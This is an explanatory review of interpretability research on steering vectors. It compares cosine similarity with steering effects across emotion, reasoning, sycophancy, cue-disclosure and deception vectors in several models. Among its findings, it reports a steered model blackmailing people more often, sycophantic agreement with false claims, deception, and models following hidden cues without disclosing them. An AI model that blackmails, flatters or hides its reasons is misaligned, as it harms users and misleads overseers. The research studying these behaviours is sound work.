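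The pattern was similar when Moshi chose its own words. Steering towards anger gave scores of 0.370 for happy and 0.189 for angry, and steering towards surprise gave 0.464 for happy and 0.143 for surprise. Steering with four random directions at the same strength left the happy score between 0.16 and 0.24 and the neutral score above 0.52, so steering in an arbitrary direction does not have this effect.

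The cosines correctly predict that sadness is the emotion that steers cleanly, but they don't predict which emotion steering will produce in place of each of the others. Anger's nearest neighbour is surprise, yet steering towards anger produces far more happiness than surprise. Steering towards happiness produces almost no anger, although cosine similarity is symmetric. It also produces twice as much surprise as steering towards surprise does. Adding the surprise vector raises the sad score by 0.15, slightly more than it raises the surprise score, even though sadness has the most distinct direction.

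Some of this comes from Moshi's starting point. In the constructed example, A, B and neutral started equal, but Moshi's ordinary voice scores roughly 160 times as high for happy as for angry. Steering towards anger cuts that ratio to 1.9. The vector therefore strongly favours anger over happiness, but anger starts so low that happiness still scores higher. Steering towards surprise cuts the ratio of happy to surprised from about 41 to 3.4. However, the happy score also doubles under the angry vector and nearly triples under the surprise vector, so some of the spillover is real.

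The surprise scores are also the least trustworthy. Speech recognition software got 24 percent of the words wrong in unsteered speech, 32 percent with the angry vector and 72 percent with the surprise vector. A classifier may not be reliable on speech that garbled.

### Removing the shared component

If the shared part of the directions causes the spillover, removing it should help. Kuli found the single direction s that best fits the four emotion directions at each layer. It accounts for 61 to 64 percent of their total squared length at the three injection layers. At layer 24, the high-arousal emotions have cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with s, while sadness has a cosine of only 0.245 in size. Kuli then kept a fraction β of each direction's component along s:

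v(β) = v − (1 − β)(v · s)s

Rescaling each resulting direction to the same length kept the steering equally strong. Removing the whole component lowered the cosine between the angry and happy directions at layer 24 from 0.69 to −0.56.

These cosines also determine how far each version of the angry vector pushes along the original angry and happy directions. The second and third columns below assume that the angry and happy directions have the same cosine with s, which would have to be about 0.895. The scores come from 240 sentences per setting:

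| Shared component kept | Push along angry | Push along happy | Angry score | Happy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.184 | 0.334 |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.288 | 0.162 |
| A quarter | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.119 | 0.081 |
| None | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.016 | 0.040 |

Removing half the component reduces the push along anger by only 5 percent but the push along happiness by a third. The output improves accordingly, with anger now ahead of happiness. The word error rate also falls from 32 to 23 percent, slightly below the unsteered rate.

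Removing still more of the shared component lowers the angry score sharply, to 0.016 when none is left, even though the gap between the two pushes keeps growing, from 0.31 with the full vector to 0.70 with no shared component. The size of the gap is therefore not all that matters. Kuli describes the final 0.016 as below the unsteered rate, but unsteered speech scored 0.001 for angry, so a small effect remains.

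The constructed example suggests why. Without the shared coordinate, a push along A moves a neutral text only along (0, 1), so it never reaches the A texts around (3, 1). Real anger probably combines high arousal with something specific to anger, and a vector that contains only the specific part does not produce an angry voice.

The repair worked less well for surprise. Removing half the shared component should leave about 95 percent of the push along surprise, but the surprise score fell from 0.139 to 0.044, while happiness stayed at 0.427. Sadness served as a control because its direction contains little of the shared component. Its score stayed between 0.64 and 0.70 at every setting, so the improvement for anger is unlikely to come from just any change to the vectors.

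### Whether Moshi can produce the emotions

Moshi may be unable to produce some emotions well, whichever vector is used. Kuli tested this by forcing the codes of real recordings through the model's output and scoring the resulting audio. The anger score of angry recordings fell from 0.791 to 0.315, so they kept 40 percent of their score. Happy recordings kept 85 percent, surprised ones 77 percent and sad ones 65 percent.

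Steering towards anger reaches 25 percent of the level in real speech, but 56 percent of the level attainable under this limit. Kuli concludes that the codec accounts for about half of anger's shortfall. The codec may also have weakened the angry vector, because the activations used to compute that vector came from the same codes.

A limited codec can explain why the anger is weak, but not why the voice sounds happy. When the forced angry recordings lost anger, neutral gained the most, rising from 0.06 to 0.27. Steering towards anger, by contrast, leaves neutral at 0.042 and doubles happiness. The repaired vector is further evidence against the codec explanation, since it raised anger to 0.288, close to the limit of 0.315, with the same model and codec.

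The explanation is weaker still for surprise. The forced recordings scored 0.459, more than three times the score from steering, and even the happy vector produced a surprise score of 0.276. Some surprise did turn into happiness in the forced recordings, but their happy score rose only from 0.08 to 0.20, far short of 0.463.

The forced recordings mainly test the codec, because the recording supplies the codes that Moshi would otherwise generate. Kuli also let Moshi continue speaking on its own after each recording. Anger then scored 0.073 and surprise 0.151, which could mean that Moshi sustains them poorly. But about 85 percent of these continuations had too little voice to score, leaving 14 to 16 clips per emotion.

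### Emotion vectors in text and image models

The best-known steering results in text models come from Sofroniew and colleagues' work on Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that, in that work, steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent, and steering towards calm reduced it to zero. These results show that the vectors influence behaviour, but we can't tell from a blackmail rate whether steering towards desperation also brought out a neighbouring emotion such as fear.

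Jeong measured cosines and steering in small models. In four instruction-tuned models, the average cosine between vectors for 20 emotions ranged from 0.36 to 0.49, and even opposites such as happy and sad had positive cosines. Steering still moved an external classifier's scores in the intended direction in 37 of 40 cases. Only one model family, Llama 3.2, appears in both sets of results, so the cosines and steering results can't be compared model by model. Most steering tests also moved between very different emotions, such as aggression and calm, where spillover into a similar emotion would be easy to miss.

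One of these tests shows that spillover can be hard to recognise. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggression towards calm, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 and that of joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. It has no label for calm, so the text may have been joyful, or joy may have been the closest available label.

Human ratings can help check a classifier's scores. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked 190 people to rate six emotions in text from a steered Llama 3 model, on a scale from 0 to 7. At the highest steering strength, the anger vector raised perceived anger from 0.91 to 3.10, but readers also noticed more disgust and sadness. The study's classifier scored these texts only about 0.2 for anger and slightly above 0.5 for disgust. Kuli's happy scores could contain a similar classifier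 error. However, emotion2vec+ gave real angry speech a happy score of only 0.030, so the error would have to be specific to steered voices.

Surprise was the hardest emotion to steer in this text model as well. Its average rating fell from 1.47 to 1.18, and readers agreed poorly about which texts sounded surprised. Diallo and colleagues don't report cosines between their vectors, so it is unclear whether overlap was responsible. The failure in both models suggests that surprise may be difficult to convey or recognise for other reasons.

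Their vectors also raise a question about Kuli's repair. Each one is the mean activation for an emotion minus the average over the other five emotions and neutral. If all six emotions share a component equally and neutral text lacks it, this subtraction removes five-sixths of it. Yet the disgust and fear vectors raised the ratings for those emotions from below 1 to almost 5. In Moshi, by contrast, the angry vector was worse than the original even when it kept a quarter of the shared component. Arousal may matter more in speech, because Moshi had to express emotion through tone of voice alone, whereas a writer can use word choice.

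Xing and colleagues removed the shared component entirely in models that read images, by subtracting the mean over six emotions from each emotion's mean activation. They added the resulting vectors while the models looked at faces, then measured the log-probability of each emotion word. In Qwen3-VL, the log-probability of the requested emotion rose by 4.96 on one set of faces, while those of the other five fell by 1.43 on average. One closely related emotion could still have risen, but the steering was much cleaner than in Moshi.

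The difference may come from the task. Qwen3-VL had to choose among emotion words for a face, so a vector only had to favour one word over the others, and most of the faces already showed some emotion. Moshi had to turn a neutral reading into an angry one, which required the part that anger shares with happiness and surprise.

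## Reasoning and sycophancy vectors: overlap without the same effect

Kuli measured the effect of every emotion vector on every emotion, and so found that the anger and surprise vectors produced happiness. Studies of other behaviours often report only the cosines between the vectors and the effect of each vector on its own behaviour. Those results can't show whether overlapping vectors do different things.

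### Backtracking and uncertainty

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for reasoning habits in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, small models that DeepSeek trained to reproduce the long written reasoning of its R1 model. The researchers collected reasoning on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label each passage, for example as recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty, or backtracking (dropping one approach for another). Each vector is the mean activation over passages with one label minus the mean over the full dataset.

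Most pairs of vectors had low cosines, except for uncertainty and backtracking, which had a moderate positive cosine in both models compared. Venhoff and colleagues expected this, because expressions of doubt often come before a change of course in a model's output. But they concluded from their steering experiments that the two behaviours are "fundamentally different mechanisms".

Some of the overlap may come from how the activations were collected. Each passage included the token just before it, so when backtracking follows doubt, the backtracking average includes a token from the doubtful passage. The labels are also imprecise. In one riddle, GPT-4o labelled a sentence as testing an example, although it ends "but that doesn't fit perfectly", which also expresses doubt.

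The steering experiments used 50 new tasks. Adding a vector increased the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that behaviour. But Venhoff and colleagues describe only each vector's effect on its own behaviour, and the results would look the same if both vectors made the model more hesitant, raising uncertainty and backtracking together. The mechanisms may be distinct, but these effects don't establish that. To support the claim, they would need to show that the backtracking vector changes backtracking much more than uncertainty, and that the uncertainty vector does the reverse.

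### The steering matrix as a test

Each entry in a steering matrix is the change from the unsteered model in one behaviour (the column) when one vector (the row) is applied. The diagonal shows whether each vector changes the behaviour it was made for, which a cosine matrix can't show because its diagonal is always 1. Unlike a cosine matrix, a steering matrix need not be symmetric, because one vector may affect a second vector's behaviour without the second affecting the first's. The columns also show which behaviours are easy to change with any vector.

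The entries need a baseline because Venhoff and colleagues measured the share of tokens devoted to each behaviour, and when one share grows, the others must shrink in total. Suppose a model spends 10 percent of its tokens on backtracking and 10 percent on uncertainty, and steering raises backtracking to 28 percent. Everything else shrinks from 90 to 72 percent, so uncertainty would fall to 8 percent even if the vector had no particular effect on it.

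*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) provides a small but complete matrix for sycophancy. In its conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user objects with a phrase such as "No, that's not true." The model then either gives in or holds its position. The researchers computed two difference-in-means vectors between replies that gave in and replies that held firm, one from replies about facts and one from replies about opinions.

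The table shows the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points, over the strengths they tested:

| Model and cosine | Vector | Effect on factual sycophancy | Effect on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 0.84 | Factual | 68 | 82 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 0.84 | Opinion | 64 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, −0.11 | Factual | 22 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, −0.11 | Opinion | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma, the two vectors are interchangeable, as their high cosine similarity suggests, and this overlap did go with off-target steering. Yet a probe that Baez and colleagues trained to tell factual from opinion sycophancy had an AUROC of 1.00, so two concepts can be inseparable in steering but easy to separate in classification. As with the warmth and empathy stories, though, the probe could rely on differences in content that cancel out of the vectors.

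The overlap between the Gemma vectors may partly reflect a stock phrase. The model's sycophantic replies include "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and "You're right to push back." For Gemma, a classifier using only the words of the reply detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama.

How one interprets the Llama results depends on whether one reads the matrix by column or by row. Baez and colleagues compare the entries in each column. The factual vector changes opinion sycophancy by 19 points and the opinion vector changes it by 59, so they conclude that Llama represents the two kinds of sycophancy more separately. But across its row, the factual vector changes factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19, so it is hardly selective, even though it is nearly perpendicular to the opinion vector.

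Using separate vectors reduced sycophancy further in Llama. With one combined vector, the lowest rates achieved without spoiling the replies were 11 percent for factual sycophancy and 14 percent for opinion sycophancy. With two vectors at independent strengths, they were 9 and 7 percent. Part of this gain comes from searching over two strengths instead of one, which gives more settings to choose from.

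### Two kinds of agreement, layer by layer

The cosine between two concepts can also change greatly from one layer to the next. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Agreement is sycophantic when the model agrees with a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine when the claim is true, such as 18 − 12 = 6. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user's claim is true.

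The researchers used nine sets of arithmetic and factual questions. They kept only questions the model reliably answered correctly without a user claim, because a model that repeats a false claim out of ignorance is not being sycophantic. For each behaviour and layer, they computed a difference in means for every question set, then took the main direction the nine vectors shared.

In Qwen3-30B, the cosines were:

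| Layers | Sycophantic and genuine agreement | Praise and either kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | About 0.99 | Below 0.2 |
| 25 | About 0.07 | Below 0.2 |
| 30 onwards | Partial realignment | Below 0.2 |

The same split between the two kinds of agreement appeared in the middle layers of four other models, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters. Someone would conclude that the model has one direction for agreement if they looked only at layer 5, and two unrelated directions if they looked only at layer 25.

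A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. The first coordinate represents whether the response agrees with the user, and the second represents whether the agreement is genuine or sycophantic. Disagreement is centred at (0, 0), genuine agreement at (1, t) and sycophantic agreement at (1, −t). In an early layer, the activations encode that the answer matches the claim but little about whether the claim is true, so t is close to 0. Later layers add the result of comparing the claim with the right answer. This increases t and moves the two agreement directions apart, even if the shared coordinate stays the same.

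The negatives also affect the cosine. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrast each behaviour with all other responses, so each kind of agreement is among the negatives for the other. Suppose a quarter of the responses are genuine agreement, a quarter are sycophantic agreement, and half are disagreement. The two directions are then proportional to (1, 2t) and (1, −2t), which gives

cosine = (1 − 4t²) / (1 + 4t²)

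A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to t = 0.035, and a cosine of 0.07 to t = 0.47. If the researchers had contrasted each behaviour only with disagreement, the directions would be (1, t) and (1, −t), with a cosine of 0.64 at t = 0.47. In this simple model, the two kinds of agreement still share a good deal at layer 25, and the near-zero cosine is due in large part to the choice of negatives.

Classification errors follow the same course. The researchers counted errors for 10,000 examples of each kind of agreement in Llama-3.3-70B:

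| Layers | True behaviour | Classified as sycophantic | Classified as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (5 to 20) | Sycophantic | 5,763 | 4,213 |
| Early (5 to 20) | Genuine | 5,072 | 4,914 |
| Late (65 to 80) | Sycophantic | 9,251 | 749 |
| Late (65 to 80) | Genuine | 579 | 9,421 |

In the early layers, the classifier is barely better than chance at separating the two kinds of agreement, although it recognises 99.8 percent of disagreements. High overlap does go with cross-classification here, and both occur because the activations don't yet contain much information about whether the claim is true. A detector built on layer 10 would confuse the two kinds of agreement, but the model distinguishes them in later layers.

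### Steering agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues added each vector to the activations and measured all three behaviours. In Qwen3-30B, the effects first appeared around layer 20. The two agreement directions almost coincide in earlier layers, where steering along either one did little, so their overlap could cause little spillover.

To summarise the steering matrix, they divided the change in the target behaviour by the change in the other behaviours and averaged this ratio over layers:

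| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

These ratios are less decisive than they look because the starting rates make spillover between the two kinds of agreement hard to see. The user's claim was true in half of the prompts, and the unsteered model answered correctly, so it agreed genuinely about 50 percent of the time and sycophantically almost never. A vector that made the model agree with everything would raise sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement at 50 percent, because the model already accepts every true claim.

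The test of genuine agreement has the same problem in reverse. Genuine agreement was already at its maximum, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered against it. A vector that made the model reject everything would lower genuine agreement but leave sycophantic agreement near 0, because it could not fall further. Separate mechanisms should produce both results, but a single direction for agreement would produce them too.

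These limits don't affect the evidence for praise in the same way, but the test measured something narrower than praise in general. The researchers made the model complete the phrase "you are" and classified the adjective it chose as negative, neutral or positive. The agreement vectors did not make these adjectives much more flattering, but this doesn't show whether they would make the model flatter users in ordinary conversation.

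A harder test gave both kinds of agreement room to move. It used 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, in which users mention common misconceptions, and steered layer 46 of Qwen3-30B. The changes are in percentage points:

| Vector and strength | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No steering (rate) | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Sycophantic, −32 | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Sycophantic, +32 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
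| Genuine, −32 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Genuine, +32 | +0.9 | +2.9 |

The genuine vector raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points, so there was room for an increase that the sycophantic vector did not produce. This is better evidence of separate effects than the controlled test provides, and it comes from the late layers, where the two directions have partly realigned. Adding the genuine vector also raised sycophantic agreement by almost a third as much as it raised genuine agreement, whereas adding the sycophantic vector hardly affected genuine agreement.

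Vennemeyer and colleagues report a selectivity of 25.7 for the sycophantic vector in this test. That figure is calculated from very small off-target changes, since 0.1 points is two or three answers. It also compares behaviours with very different starting rates. Subtracting the sycophantic vector removed 9 percent of the sycophantic agreements and about 3 percent of the genuine ones. By this proportional measure, the vector is about three times as effective on sycophantic agreement as on genuine agreement, rather than 26 times.

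The researchers also removed the directions for one behaviour from the activations and tried to detect the others. In the later layers, detection of a behaviour fell to chance only when they removed its own directions. In the first ten layers, removing genuine agreement also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, as expected if the two share a direction there. Steering with a vector remained selective after they removed the other behaviours' directions from it. They ran that test on the controlled prompts, so the limits on the starting rates apply to it too.

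### Aligned vectors with little effect

Two vectors can also point in similar directions without changing behaviour much. Nguyen and colleagues tried to make models more open about why they chose an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with an added cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue was an appeal to a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about the grading code, or an unethical insider tip. A model that follows the cue without mentioning it gives a misleading account of its reasoning. The vectors contrast reasoning that mentions the cue with reasoning that does not.

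In Qwen-3.5 9B, the researchers compared professor-cue vectors from three question sets and from all three combined. The cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance. But steering barely changed how often the model mentioned the cue on two of the question sets, and raised the rate by only about 5 points on the third, GPQA. The researchers therefore found a similar direction each time, but the similarity doesn't show that this direction determines what the model mentions.

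In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for the professor, metadata and insider-tip cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, and steering worked better. With the professor cue, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue from 62 to 89 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The increase was 10 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 6 points on GPQA. The model followed the cue only slightly more often. On MMLU, it chose the suggested answer 32 percent of the time before steering and 35 percent after, while the share of those choices it left unexplained fell from 31 to 5 percent. But accuracy dropped by 7 points.

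The cosines between cues also depend on the layer. Nguyen and colleagues chose a layer for each vector by testing where a probe best predicted mentions of the cue, so the four Gemma-3 12B vectors come from layers 7 to 41. In the smaller Gemma-3 4B, the vectors for the grading and insider-tip cues came from layers 33 and 15 and had a cosine of −0.84. When the researchers built vectors for the same cues from template answers and took both from layer 17, the cosine was 0.91. The construction method changed as well as the layers, so the layers may not explain the whole reversal. Steering had almost no effect in Gemma-3 4B.

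Nguyen and colleagues also applied each vector to every cue and every question set. The effect depended mostly on the cue or question set they applied the vector to, rather than the one it came from. Across question sets, a vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector made for the test questions, but at only 0.22 with its own effect on the questions it came from. Shared noise inflates the 0.97 correlation, because both effects were measured on the same test questions. When the two effects were measured on separate halves of those questions, the correlation was 0.75, and the researchers attribute the remaining shortfall to the smaller samples.

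A cosine matrix cannot show this pattern because it doesn't measure how easily each test setting responds. One BBH vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector, yet it increased mentions of the cue on MMLU.

A vector can change a behaviour and still have an entry near zero in a steering matrix, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. When Gemma-3 12B was steered, 15 percent of all responses started mentioning the grading cue and another 15 percent stopped mentioning it, leaving a net change of about 1 point. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* likewise notes that a vector with a positive average effect can be counterproductive on some inputs. Counting the changes in each direction separately would show whether a low off-target average reflects selectivity or two opposite effects.

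### Selectivity at other strengths

Steering that is selective at one strength may not be selective at another, as both the softmax and the threshold units showed in the constructed example.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested strengths of 2 and 4 in three models and found selective effects at both. These strengths differ only by a factor of two, and the limits on the starting rates apply at both. The TruthfulQA test used only a strength of 32 in each direction, so it doesn't show how the off-target effect develops from smaller strengths.

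Baez and colleagues offer better evidence because they tested a range of strengths for every entry in their matrix. A straight line fitted the change in sycophancy well in seven of the eight cases, with an R² of at least 0.92. If the target effect and the spillover both grow linearly with strength, their ratio stays about the same. In Llama, opinion sycophancy should therefore respond about three times as strongly to the opinion vector as to the factual vector at any tested strength.

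The exception was the effect of Llama's opinion vector on factual sycophancy, where R² was only 0.52. This spillover did not grow steadily with strength, so a test at one strength could overstate or understate it. Baez and colleagues also limited the range to strengths at which at most 10 percent of replies were unclassifiable, so the linear trends may not hold outside that range.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect barely depended on steering strength. With the professor cue on MMLU, Gemma-3 12B mentioned the cue 28, 26 and 28 points more often at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The effect must therefore have levelled off below 2.5, and any selective range may lie at strengths they did not test. At 5, steering already made an average of 2 to 3 percent more of the responses repetitive or incoherent. At much higher strengths, such damage could change the measured rate of any behaviour,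 whichever direction the researcher added.

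## Directions with low cosine that do the same job

Two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still detect the same concept or steer a model in the same way. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the difference-in-means vectors for the same behaviour but had comparable effects.

### Directions the data never use

Suppose every activation x in a dataset has the same value c along some vector n. Adding n to a probe's weights w gives

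(w + n)ᵀx = wᵀx + c

Every score shifts by the same amount, c, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, and moving the threshold by c keeps every decision the same. For example, if the second coordinate is always 2, the weights (1, 0) give the activations (5, 2) and (−1, 2) scores of 5 and −1. The weights (1, 3) give them scores of 11 and 5, so the gap is still 6.

If n is perpendicular to w and three times as long, the cosine between w and w + n is 1/√10, or 0.32. If two probes add different vectors of this length to w, and those vectors are perpendicular to w and to each other, the cosine between the probes is 1/10. If one probe adds n and the other subtracts it, the cosine is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, and the probes still make the same decisions. The Mahalanobis cosine is 1 in all these cases because the probes' scores are perfectly correlated.

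Ordinary training seldom adds a component along n. Each step of logistic regression changes w by a weighted sum of the training activations, which has no component along n if the data are centred, so a probe that starts at zero never acquires one. A difference in means also has no component along n, because both class means have the same value there. Trained probes usually differ along directions where the data vary slightly, as the truthfulness probes did.

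The two probes are equivalent only on data that do not vary along n. Steering with w + n also breaks the equivalence, because it moves activations along n to values that never occur in the data. In the example with a cosine of 0.32, n accounts for 90 percent of the steering vector's squared length, and the probe's accuracy does not measure how later layers respond to that part.

### Five probes for one behaviour

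*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, by Bajwa and Poesio, tests whether equally accurate probes also steer equally well. They trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B for each of three behaviours: deception, sycophancy, and recognising high-stakes situations. Two probes used difference in means and two used logistic regression. In each pair, one probe used the last token and the other averaged over tokens. The fifth, an attention probe, learned both a direction and how much weight to give each token.

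For steering, they added a direction to the activations of a transcript that did not show the behaviour, then asked the model whether it did. An effect of 0 means the answer did not change, and 1 means it moved as far as the usual gap between transcripts without and with the behaviour. They steered with three of the five probes, leaving out the two last-token ones. The table shows results on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data:

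| Behaviour | Probe | AUROC | Effect at strength 1 | Effect at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Difference in means | 1.000 | 0.30 | 1.53 |
| Deception | Logistic regression | 1.000 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Deception | Attention | 1.000 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| High stakes | Difference in means | 0.962 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression | 0.993 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| High stakes | Attention | 0.996 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
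| Sycophancy | Difference in means | 0.928 | −0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy | Logistic regression | 0.970 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | Attention | 0.974 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

All three deception probes detect deception perfectly, yet steering at strength 2 with the difference in means has almost 12 times the effect of steering with logistic regression. For sycophancy, logistic regression and the attention probe are almost equally accurate, but only the attention probe steers noticeably. The deception comparison is the most direct, because the detection layer, 12, is among the layers the researchers steered. For the other two behaviours, they steered with directions refitted at least nine layers before the detection layer.

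Some of the gap may come from how Bajwa and Poesio set the steering strength. They scaled each direction so that strength 1 covers the distance between the average activations with and without the behaviour, as measured along that direction. Only the difference in means covers the full distance. If a direction has cosine c with the difference in means, its scaled vector is c times as long and covers only c² of the distance between the averages. At a cosine of 0.5, that is a quarter. Logistic regression may therefore steer weakly partly because its steering vector is shorter.

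The methods also differ in detection, despite the perfect scores on the deception test, which used only about 61 facts. On a harder set of role-play dialogues, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the difference in means and 0.66 for the attention probe.

Even the ranking of the steering vectors depends on the measure. The researchers also had the model write its own replies while steered, and a second language model rated how deceptive they were from 1 to 10. In one set of deception scenarios, steering with the logistic regression vector at strength 2 made the model slightly less likely to call a transcript deceptive. But the same vector raised the average rating of its replies from 2.1 to 3.5, more than either of the other two vectors. Each average covers only 24 replies, so this ordering is uncertain.

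Even if a direction can be used both to detect a concept and to steer the model, the model may not normally use that direction. The forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* points out that pushing an activation far enough along a merely correlated direction can move it across a decision boundary.

### More than 800 perpendicular "write code" vectors

Jacob G-W (2024) gave an early example of perpendicular steering vectors with the same effect in the LessWrong post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*. The post starts from a vector that made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in Python code. An automated search had found this vector by looking for additions at layer 8 that greatly changed the activations at layer 16.

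G-W then used gradient descent to find more vectors at layer 8 that produced the same average activation at layer 16 as the first, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The model has 2,048 dimensions, so there could be at most 2,048 such vectors. Most of the vectors produced code until somewhere in the 800s. The effect then became less reliable, and by about the 1,300th vector, most produced ordinary refusals. The optimisation used a single prompt, but G-W reports that the effect carried over to other prompts.

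The new vectors did not have the same effect as the original at the same length. The original had a length of 7, while the new ones grew to about 20. When G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code.

G-W suggested that a model might store a common concept like coding in several places, so that it can use whichever interferes least with whatever else it is representing, but doubted that this would require 800 directions. Another suggestion was that the optimisation had found artificial inputs unlike anything the model normally produces. The vectors' unusual lengths fit that explanation, but G-W counted it as evidence against it that the number of working vectors differed between behaviours.

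In the discussion below the post, a reader proposed that there is a single coding direction d and that every vector has a small component along it. But the squared cosines between d and a set of perpendicular vectors cannot add up to more than 1, so 800 vectors with equal cosines can each have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then push the activation at most 0.7 along d. Random vectors of length 20 in 2,048 dimensions push along d with a standard deviation of 0.44, so roughly one in 18 would push at least that far and should make the model write code if d were all that mattered.

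Averages of the coding vectors are also evidence against a purely linear explanation. Averaging shrinks only the unrelated parts of the vectors and keeps their push along d, so an average should still produce code. But the average of the first 20, whose length was only 20/√20, or about 4.5, produced a refusal. Averages did produce code after G-W scaled them up, so the effect depends on the total length of the push and not just on its component along one direction.

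In a follow-up comparison, the different coding vectors led to nearly parallel activations at layer 16, whereas random vectors did not. The optimisation was designed to achieve this, so the result doesn't explain why so many solutions exist. It does show that the model maps these vectors, which are perpendicular at layer 8, to similar activations over the next eight layers.

### Directions that later layers ignore

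Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect many equivalent steering vectors. Adding a small multiple αv of a steering vector v to the activation changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then v and v + n have approximately the same effect, whatever the cosine between them.

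This resembles the algebra for probes, but here n is a direction that has no effect on the later layers, whereas for a probe it is a direction along which the data do not vary. A direction can have one property without the other. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that J maps to zero on one prompt may matter on another. The proof shows that equivalent vectors exist wherever J maps some direction to zero, but not that the same vectors are equivalent on every prompt.

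To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The additions changed trait scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. However, the added vectors had a length of 1, and the formula for the steering vectors does not rescale the steering vectors. If a steering vector has a length of 10, the sum has a cosine of 0.995 with the original, so similar scores would be unsurprising.

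They also measured the raw output scores, this time adding vectors of the same length as the steering vector. In Llama, adding the perpendicular vector changed these scores 54 to 84 percent as much as adding the steering vector did, and in Qwen 85 to 105 percent as much. These directions clearly affect the later layers and change the next-token predictions, though perhaps in ways that have little to do with formality or sentiment.

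Another test compared the difference in means with the first principal component, the direction along which the same activations varied most. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the average trait scores they produced never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 and produced scores 0.19 standard deviations apart. Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret this as equivalent steering. But two vectors that both barely change sentiment would also produce similar scores, and the comparison doesn't include the unsteered model, which is needed to check that each vector has an effect.

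### Text vectors that steer images

Zeng and colleagues ran a better test, because they compared every steered output with an unsteered one. For each concept, they computed one vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of images, then used each vector to steer both text and images. They measured transfer as recovery, which is the effect of the vector from the other medium divided by the effect of the vector from the same medium. A recovery of 1 means the two vectors work equally well.

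These are the results for the middle layers of UniAR:

| Concept | Cosine between text and image vectors | Recovery, text vector on images | Recovery, image vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth (near or far) | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
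| Left or right | −0.02 | 0.07 | Not measurable |

Depth is the clearest example of vectors that transfer despite a near-zero cosine. Its text and image vectors are barely more similar than random directions, but each has nearly the full effect in the other medium. Size transfers only from text to images, and left–right does not transfer at all, so a large push in any direction is not enough to pass the test. From the cosines alone, one would expect the same result for all three.

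The cosine still helps predict recovery in some cases. Across seven concepts and three ranges of layers in UniAR, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.76 for text vectors applied to images, but only 0.17 for image vectors applied to text. Across all three models and both directions of transfer, it was 0.38.

Emu3.5, another model that generates both text and images, has cosines near zero for most concepts. In its middle layers, average recovery is higher than in UniAR for text vectors on images, but lower for image vectors on text. The two size vectors in Emu3.5 have a cosine of −0.02, and the text vector's recovery on images is 1.44. That recovery is probably high largely because it is calculated by dividing by a small effect, since image vectors in Emu3.5 steered images only about half as well as those in UniAR (0.44 compared with 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1).

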